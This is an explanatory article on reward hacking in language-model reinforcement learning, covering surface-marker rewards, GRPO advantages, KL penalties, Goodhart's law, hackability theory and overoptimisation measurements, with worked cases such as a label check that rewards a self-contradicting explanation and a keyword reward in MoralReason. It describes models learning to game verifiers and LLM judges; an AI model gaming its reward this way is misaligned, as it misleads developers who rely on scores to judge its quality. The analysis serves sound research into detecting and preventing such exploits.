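# Reward hacking through surface markers, and how well LLM judges resist it

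## Reward functions, rule checks and LLM judges

In machine learning, reward hacking means raising a model's training score through behaviour that doesn't serve the score's purpose, or works against it. In language models it often involves surface markers, which are features of a text, such as labels, keywords and tags, that a program can detect without understanding the text. If training rewards the marker alone, a model can learn to produce the marker without the quality it is supposed to indicate. Many developers now use a second language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, to do the scoring. A judge can detect a contradiction that a string comparison misses, but models in training have found ways to exploit judges too.

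A tutorial from the company behind ChatGPT supplies a convenient example. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, describes a model that answers questions about a fictional firm's security policy. Each answer has two fields: a label named "compliant", which must read "yes", "no" or "needs review", and a short written explanation. One question is whether the firm has a dedicated security team. The policy mentions such a team, so the right label is "yes". Suppose the model returns this:

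> compliant: yes
>
> explanation: The policy makes no provision for a security team, so the firm does not meet this requirement.

A string match on the label compares "yes" with "yes" and returns 1, the full reward. The explanation contradicts the label and misreports the policy, but the string match doesn't check the explanation, so neither error lowers the reward.

In OpenAI's own, more careful configuration, the string match supplies half of the reward, and a judge model supplies the other half by scoring the explanation from 0 to 1 against a reference explanation. A competent judge would score the earlier explanation 0, for a total reward of 0.5. But the judge's prompt contains the explanation without the label, so no component compares the label with the explanation. The two agree only if each happens to match its own reference.

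### How training acts on a reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write. The model, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt. Training repeats a cycle that OpenAI sums up as sample, grade, update. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset and samples several outputs from the policy. A reward function gives each output a number. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The number is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what the designers want, and it is the only feedback the optimiser receives.

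A common recipe for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the outputs to one prompt with each other. Each output receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

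In a group of eight outputs where one earns a reward of 1 and seven earn 0, the mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The rewarded output therefore gets a normalised reward of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tabulates these values for larger groups, where a lone success gets +3.87 among 16 outputs and +7.94 among 64. Training therefore pushes harder towards a successful output when success is rarer in its group.

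Suppose the only success is the self-contradicting answer about the security team. It gets an advantage of +2.65, while a careful answer that explains the policy correctly but carries the label "needs review" gets −0.38. When GRPO scores whole outputs, it assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or a piece of one), so the update makes the false explanation more likely along with the correct label.

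If all eight outputs in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

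Training cannot reinforce a trick that the policy never samples, but the trick doesn't have to be common. One that appears in 5% of outputs turns up at least once in about a third of groups of eight (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Once all eight outputs use the trick and get the reward, their advantages are zero, so the reward no longer pushes the policy to stop using it.

### The KL penalty

GRPO as DeepSeek published it also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a reference model from the training objective. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* describes such penalties as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model. With the penalty, training favours an output style far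 from the starting distribution only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty applies to any shift, so it discourages a sound new proof technique as much as a trick that shifts the probabilities equally far.

The strength of the KL penalty depends on its coefficient, which varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek used 0.001 for its later reasoning models, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Under the formula in that paper, an output that the policy has made ten times as likely as the reference model did incurs a divergence term of about 1.4. Multiplied by 0.001, that is 0.0014, while advantages routinely exceed 1. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it drifted in total. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for training mathematical agents, omits the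 penalty to make exploration easier. A modern training run may therefore have little or no KL penalty to keep the policy from learning an easy exploit.

### Rules as reward functions

A verifier is any component that decides whether an output counts as correct. The simplest verifiers are rules, such as a string match, which compares part of the output with a fixed text. OpenAI's *Graders* guide describes exact matches and a looser operation that returns 1 whenever the input contains the reference, so "yesterday" passes when the reference is "yes". A regular expression checks for a pattern, such as an opening tag, then any text, then a closing tag.

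Other rules test more of the task itself. An answer comparison extracts the final answer from a mathematical solution and applies hand-written equivalence rules, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. A unit test runs a program on prepared inputs and compares its output with the expected results. A program needs at least some working behaviour to pass a unit test, whereas a response can match a tag pattern just by including the tags. A rule that gives reward when a surface marker is present, as a tag pattern does, is a surface check.

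Rules take little compute and give repeatable results, and the people who write them can see exactly what they reward. But a rule covers only what its writer put into it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that a rule may reject a geometry answer of 90° because the reference reads 0.5π, or fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". OpenAI notes that an exact-match check can similarly fail an otherwise correct function call because it contains 1 instead of 1.0.

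### Models as reward functions

The other verifiers are models. A learned reward model is a network that developers train on examples of better and worse outputs so that it can score new ones. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times, in shuffled order, because the order tends to bias such comparisons. The team also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset. Otherwise the reward model might have learned to treat length, a surface marker, as a sign of quality.

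An LLM judge is a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict or a score, following a written prompt. It needs no extra training, though some developers add it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge that has a reference answer as a function of the question, the reference answer and the policy's output. The function returns YES or NO, which training converts into a reward of 1 or 0. This reward enters the advantage formula just as the result of a string match would.

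A judge without a reference answer receives only the question and the output, so it must rely on its own knowledge for any facts the verdict depends on. A rubric judge marks the output against a list of written criteria one by one, such as whether a medical answer names the right drug and warns about an interaction. The marks add up to partial credit, which makes unanimous groups rarer under GRPO. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes a yes-or-no reward as a control to expose the stall in learning that unanimous groups cause.

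### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a bad output (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). The table sorts 1,000 hypothetical outputs by true quality and by the verifier's decision.

| | Output is correct | Output is bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 430 | 4 (false positives) | 434 |
| Verifier rejects | 70 (false negatives) | 496 | 566 |
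| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 430 of 434, or 99.1%. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, 430 of 500, or 86%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts, 4 of 500, or 0.8%. The counts are invented, but they match the precision above 99% and average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues report for rule-based verifiers in mathematics.

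In a reward function, a false negative withholds reward from good work and slows learning. A false positive rewards bad work, and training then produces more of it. An overall FPR can therefore be misleading. Suppose that five of the 500 bad outputs consist of the single word "Solution", and that the verifier accepts four of those five and no other bad output. The overall FPR is still 0.8%, but for this kind of output it is 80%, and the policy could learn to write only that word. The FPR is most useful when it is reported separately for each kind of bad output, as Zhao and colleagues do for each near-empty reply they tried.

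Precision has a related weakness, since it depends on what the policy currently writes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, shows how quickly precision can collapse. In one set of GRPO runs, each of which sampled only 320 responses, the share of test outputs the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Precision therefore fell from about 44% to about 2%. The starting policy already exploited the verifier often, so the experiment shows how fast an existing hack can spread and less about how fast a new one appears.

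### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules, and where rules ran out

DeepSeek's choice of rewards for its reasoning models became a common pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, received two rule-based rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a math problem matched the known one, or whether submitted code passed test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model placed its reasoning between designated tags. This is a surface check, but DeepSeek used it together with a check on the answer.

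*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper adds that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also explained why the team had abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The team also thought that a model-based reward for steps would inevitably lead to hacking.

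With rules alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that rules can be enough where answers are checkable, but little evidence about essays or advice. To train the full R1 model on general prompts, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. A plot in its paper shows the helpfulness reward rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. Judged by the reward alone, the model would have seemed to be improving, though this is a single example from DeepSeek's own training.

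DeepSeek singled out writing as an unsolved case. String comparison can't determine whether a story is good, and two excellent answers to a request for advice may have almost no sentences in common. As a stopgap, DeepSeek had people write supervised examples for such tasks and limited the reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. Other developers usually used an LLM judge. OpenAI recommends one for rich, open-ended answers "when code falls short", and warns in the same guide that models in training sometimes learn to exploit model graders.

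DeepSeek has since moved in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, with a generative one that uses rubrics to reason about an output. The policy network is also the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles at once. The developers describe the resulting scores as highly robust and say that they needed little human annotation. However, the network may overlook the same flaws when it grades as when it writes.

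## Why optimisation exploits the gap between a reward and its purpose

People collected rewards for surface markers long before language models existed. In French colonial Hanoi, a rat extermination programme paid a bounty for each rat tail, on the assumption that a tail meant a dead rat. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), the rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so they could breed and supply more tails. A tail from a living rat earned the full bounty, just as a correct label in the security example earned full reward despite the explanation underneath it.

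The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes, which often occur together.

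In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error. The highest scores reflect both real merit and lucky errors, so the winners are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the extremal variant, selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

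The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure directly. A teacher who alters grades raises the average without teaching anyone anything, and a model that learns to print the rewarded label regardless of the facts does much the same. The adversarial variant involves other agents who react to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. The rat catchers are one example, and another is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Only this variant requires an agent with its own aims. The other mechanisms affect any search that ranks candidates by a proxy, including GRPO.

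Reward hacking occurred in reinforcement learning before language models. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a boat-racing game from 2016 in which the agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. They also describe a robot from 2017 that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which the reward model scored as a success.

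### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when this kind of failure is possible at all. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the two functions are unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

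Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is the value to the owner, which is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because the robot can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

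So some simplified rewards are safe when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The main theorem, which covers policies that act with probabilities, is much less encouraging. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means a region where every probability can shift a little in any direction. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

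For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is the sum of each output's probability times its reward, so it's a linear function of the probabilities. Unless two such functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other.

The label check from the security example illustrates the difference that probabilities make. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 if it has the right label and a consistent explanation, and 0 otherwise. Compare three policies that each do one thing every time:

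| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward (label check) |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, consistent explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Right label, contradictory explanation | 0 | 1 |
| No label | 0 | 0 |

The true and proxy rewards don't rank any two policies here in opposite order, so the label check is unhackable on this set. It becomes hackable if we add a policy that gives the consistent answer half the time and omits the label the other half. That policy's true and proxy rewards are both 0.5. The always-contradictory policy beats it on the proxy, 1 to 0.5, but loses on the true reward, 0 to 0.5. Language models assign some probability to every possible output, so mixtures like this are normal.

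For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a technical condition that the original statement lacked, and describes the oversight as minor.)

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if no training run would ever move from one policy to the other. They also point out that the definition counts harmless failures. For example, an agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but nobody would blame the dishwashing reward for that. The theorem therefore shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Predicting whether training would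 make that change requires a model of training.

### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

The usual model is the objective with a KL penalty. For one prompt, with outputs y, reward r(y), starting model π₀ and penalty coefficient β, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

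r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In short, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that π\* maximises the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β times (log Z minus the KL divergence of π from π\*). The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so every other policy scores lower. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and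 exp(reward/β) as the evidence. They also note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie.

A label check gives a reward of 1 if the output has the label and 0 if it doesn't. The optimum multiplies the starting probability of every labelled output by exp(1/β), and that of every other output by exp(0), which is 1. The probabilities of all labelled outputs therefore rise in the same proportion, so the ratio between any two of them is the same as in the starting model.

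Suppose the starting model produces the label with consistent content 10% of the time, the label with contradictory content 30% of the time, and no label 60% of the time. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimisation.

| Output | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, consistent | 10% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Label, contradictory | 30% | 48% | 74% | 75% |
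| No label | 60% | 36% | 1% | 0% |

Three quarters of the final model's answers contradict their label, even though the check gave both kinds of labelled answer the same reward. Contradictory answers are more common in the final model because they were three times as common at the start. If the starting shares were reversed, with 30% consistent and 10% contradictory, the same check would produce a model that is consistent 75% of the time. If the reward also required the label to agree with the content, it would multiply the contradictory answers by 1 instead, and the consistent ones would approach 100% as β approached zero.

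Whether training made this model worse depends on how much harm a contradictory answer does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the term reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy it started from. If a contradictory answer is worth nothing, the model improved by that standard, because the share of sound answers rose from 10% to 25%. If a contradictory answer does as much harm as a sound one does good, the average true value fell from −0.2 to −0.5. The average reward from the label check rises from 0.4 to 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

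### A judge with one rare mistake

Stronger optimisation against a pass-or-fail check removes rejected outputs without changing the mix of accepted ones. If a judge gives graded scores, stronger optimisation favours exploits over honest work even when the exploits score only slightly higher.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, shows from the formula that the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities at the optimum is their starting ratio times exp(reward difference/β). Suppose a judge's scores vary a little from run to run, so that each sound answer gets 0.9 on average, while one worthless output, the exploit, always gets 1.0. Sound answers make up 10% of the starting model's outputs and the exploit makes up 0.1%, so the starting ratio of the exploit to sound answers is 0.01.

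At β = 0.1, the ratio of exploit to sound answers becomes 0.01 × exp(0.1/0.1), or about 0.03, so the exploit is still rare. The two are equally common at a β of about 0.022. At β = 0.02 the ratio is 0.01 × exp(0.1/0.02), or about 1.5, and at β = 0.01 it is about 220. The judge is the same at every β, and it gives sound answers close to its maximum score.

The formula applies to single outputs, not to a group's average, so it matters how the sound answers come to average 0.9. If a judge always gives the same nine in ten of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, the group still averages 0.9. But training can then shift towards the accepted answers, which score the same as the exploit, so the ratio never gets much above 0.011, however small β becomes. In this model, an exploit overtakes honest work only if it outscores the best honest outputs. A judge that scores all good work slightly below full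 marks may therefore be more dangerous than one that wrongly fails some of it.

Periodic resets of the reference model, which DeepSeek used for R1, also weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so k rounds have the same optimum as one round with β/k. Five rounds at the apparently safe β of 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at 0.02, and that optimum favours the exploit. In the paper's experiments, however, resets led to significantly higher true reward than a lower β did, even where the proxy rewards matched. The optimum alone can't explain this difference, so the paper examines the dynamics of the optimisation.

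### Measuring the rise and fall of true quality

The classic measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its models were from the GPT-3 generation and are tiny by current standards, but later work still uses its design. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to evaluate them.

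They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does shift the distribution of responses, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed two formulas:

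best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. In both formulas, a sets the initial gain and b the eventual decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

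Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to data without deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Somewhat surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers tried only those two sizes.

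Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to variants of Goodhart's law. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score would add an average of Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold score, or half a point if the variances are equal. This gain is always positive, so regressional error of this kind can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. In their example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

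El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are less rare. A worthless output with a perfect score is an example of a very large discrepancy.

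The experiments also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. When its strength was varied, the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the true gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget K or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Raising K therefore helps only up to about log M, beyond which the policy risks over-optimising the proxy. When data is the constraint, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand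 comparisons to a trillion.

These results measure the gap between two models, and the gold model is itself an imperfect measure of what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also suspect that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and caution against extrapolating to models that could.

### What the theory leaves out

Real training may not reach π\*, partly because a pass-or-fail reward without a penalty doesn't distinguish between the many policies that always pass. Dymetman argues that a network that can't represent π\* exactly will tend, as β shrinks, to collapse onto a small number of accepted outputs instead of keeping the starting model's proportions. Ordinary gradient steps also push towards collapse, because when two outputs have equal reward, the more common one gains probability faster. In the label example, a single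 stock phrase that contradicts the label could displace all other outputs.

Another reason is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a small transformer, 64 multiplication problems and only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. Their verifier accepted the right answer to each problem and one planted wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. According to the formula, this number shouldn't matter, and wrong answers should keep their starting share of the rewarded probability, about 13%.

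With GRPO and groups of eight, that share fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by about 66 points when all the problems had the same one. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others too, and when the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely. The effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, varied with the optimiser and the learning rate. Still, the result is a bad sign for surface checks, because they accept a label with the wrong content on every prompt in the dataset. For such checks, the 75% in the earlier table could be an underestimate.

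Li and colleagues planted their wrong answers during the supervised stage, so the model could already produce them when reinforcement learning began. Without such planting, training may never sample the exploit, and the theory's largest omission is that it doesn't account for this. With the judge from the earlier example and β at 0.001, the formula multiplies the exploit's probability relative to sound answers by exp(100), a 44-digit number. Even if the exploit starts with a probability of one in a billion, the formula predicts that the model will produce almost nothing else. But a run that draws a million outputs has only about a 0.1% chance of sampling the exploit even once if its probability stays at that starting value. Updates on similar outputs can raise the probability during training, and experiments are needed to show how often that happens with real judges.

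## Rewards for labels, keywords and formats

Many published training recipes include a surface check, usually as a small bonus alongside a check on the answer. *ReasonXL* (2026), a project on reasoning in languages other than English, uses a typical format reward. It gives 0.1 for a tag that opens the reasoning, 0.3 for a complete pair of tags, 0.1 for a boxed answer, and 0.5 if the reasoning ends before the box appears. An empty pair of tags followed by a random number in a box therefore earns the full 1.0, but misses the recipe's separate reward for a correct answer.

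The reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) adds a length score that reaches 1 at 50 words, the share of distinct words, and 0.3 for any sentence-ending punctuation. It subtracts 0.3 from texts of fewer than five words. Fifty different words picked at random from a dictionary, with a full stop at the end, score 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3, the most these formulas allow. (The paper gives the maximum as about 1.3, which doesn't match its own formulas.) A sound explanation of 100 words, 65 of them distinct, scores only 1.95. The developers acknowledge that the reward doesn't measure medical correctness, and rely on earlier supervised training to keep the model factual.

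### A reward for moral keywords

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) combined a label check with a keyword count to get a model to apply one moral framework to dilemmas it had not seen before. The three frameworks were utilitarianism, which aims to produce the most good; deontology, which is about duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which is about character. Its 680 dilemmas came from an existing dataset, and human annotators had disagreed about which of the two actions in each was better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under each framework and picked an action, which became the aligned action for that framework.

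In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, while the deontological and virtue labels are to refuse.

For *MoralReason* (2026), An and Du trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, once for each framework. They used GRPO with groups of four outputs on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks disagree. A rule extracts the chosen action from each output. The aligned action earns +3, the misaligned one −1, and an unclear decision −3. The keyword reward adds 0.3 for each listed framework word that appears in the reasoning, up to a cap of 2.0. Each word counts once, so seven different words reach the cap. The project page gives utility, duty and virtue as examples of the concepts behind the lists.

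| Decision | No keywords | Seven or more keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned action | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Misaligned action | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unclear | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An and Du chose the cap to rule out what they call superficial alignment, where the reasoning has the right keywords but the decision goes against the framework. The totals bear them out on this point. The worst aligned answer earns 3.0 and the best misaligned one 1.0, so no number of keywords makes up for the wrong action. Their project page makes a stronger claim, that the cap forces the model to align both its choice and its reasoning style. But the reward never tests whether the reasoning supports the choice. Suppose the model in the deontological run answers the soldier's dilemma like this:

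> reasoning: Duty is a sentimental notion and should carry no weight here. Only results matter, and sparing this man will encourage others on his side to surrender.
>
> decision: I refuse to kill the enemy combatant.

The answer picks the aligned action for a utilitarian reason and rejects deontology, but it still earns 3.3 if "duty" is on the list. It would earn the maximum of 5.0 if it named and dismissed six more listed words. An answer that forbids killing a helpless person whatever the consequences is deontological, but it earns only 3.0 if it uses none of the listed words.

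### What the cap does inside a group

The cap limits the raw reward, but GRPO trains on advantages, which depend on the spread of rewards in a group. The table gives the advantages for four possible groups.

| Rewards | How the first output differs from the other three | Advantage of first output | Advantage of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, −1, −1 | It alone chooses the aligned action | +1.73 | −0.58 |
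| 5, 3, 3, 3 | All are aligned, and it alone has keywords | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3.3, 3, 3, 3 | All are aligned, and it alone has one keyword | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | All are misaligned, and it alone has keywords | +1.73 | −0.58 |

When all four outputs choose the same action, the keywords alone determine the advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the keyword reward, so a single word worth 0.3 affects the advantage as much as the choice of action does in the first row. If the output with the keywords is the contradictory one, training reinforces the contradiction at full strength.

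Unanimous groups become more common as the model learns the task. A model that picks the aligned action half the time produces a unanimous group of four 12.5% of the time (0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴). This rises to about 66% for a model that picks it 90% of the time, and about 81% at 95%. In mixed groups, an aligned answer can still be penalized for lacking keywords. If the rewards are 5, 5, 3 and 1, the mean is 3.5, so the aligned answer without keywords, which scores 3, gets an advantage of about −0.30, even though another output chose the wrong action.

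The last row of the table is also a problem for An and Du's narrower claim. Every output in that group has the wrong action, and training favours the one that describes it in the framework's vocabulary, which is superficial alignment by their own definition. Rewarding keywords only when the action is aligned would fix this case, but the contradictory answer about the soldier would still get the keyword bonus.

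An and Du added the keyword reward to avoid sparse rewards, which leave GRPO little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends graded rewards for the same reason, but warns that a model can exploit any graded reward that it can earn without getting closer to a correct answer. Verma trained a search agent with a reward for word overlap between its answer and the reference. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

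An and Du didn't measure whether MoralReason's models learned to contradict themselves. Their alignment score depends only on the chosen actions. It rescales the model's agreement with the three frameworks so that the scores add up to 1. On 50 held-out dilemmas, the starting model scored 0.207 for utilitarianism, 0.207 for deontology and 0.586 for virtue ethics. The utilitarian run raised the utilitarianism score to 0.964. In the deontological run, the deontology score peaked at 0.657 halfway through training and then declined. The virtue run never raised the virtue ethics score above its starting value.

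These are the best scores each run reached on the held-out dilemmas, so they are somewhat optimistic. They are decent evidence that the +3 and −1 taught the model which action to pick in two of the three cases, but they don't show its reasons for picking it. An and Du write that keyword signals may miss moral nuance, and they suggest replacing them with metrics that take account of meaning, or with learned evaluators. A judge model that compares the label with the content would be one such evaluator.

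### When format is the only reward

One small open experiment tested what a model learns from a surface check by making it the only reward. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and 100 grade-school math problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer between tags, but the reward checked only the tags.

| Training step | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
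| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

The model lost nearly all of its math ability, mostly within the first 20 steps. By then almost every output earned the same reward, so the later updates had very little signal, and none that could restore the accuracy.

This is worse than the formula for the optimal policy implies. The formula keeps accepted outputs in their original proportions, so accuracy would have stayed near 23% if the tagged answers had been as accurate as the rest before training. Either the tagged answers were already much less accurate, or training shifted the model towards wrong answers within the accepted set. The experiment can't show which happened, and it was a single run with 50 test problems.

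A second run in the same experiment rewarded accuracy and format together, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Correct formatting rose from 39.0% to 83.8% and accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5%, so the format bonus did no visible harm when combined with a larger reward for accuracy. It can still do harm if the problems are too hard, because the model can then earn only the format points. According to Verma, this is why users in online forums often report a format reward of 1.0 with an accuracy of exactly zero and ask if it is a bug. Verma's remedy is to reward format only when the answer is correct. But a model that never gets the answer right then receives no reward, which leaves GRPO with no signal to learn from.

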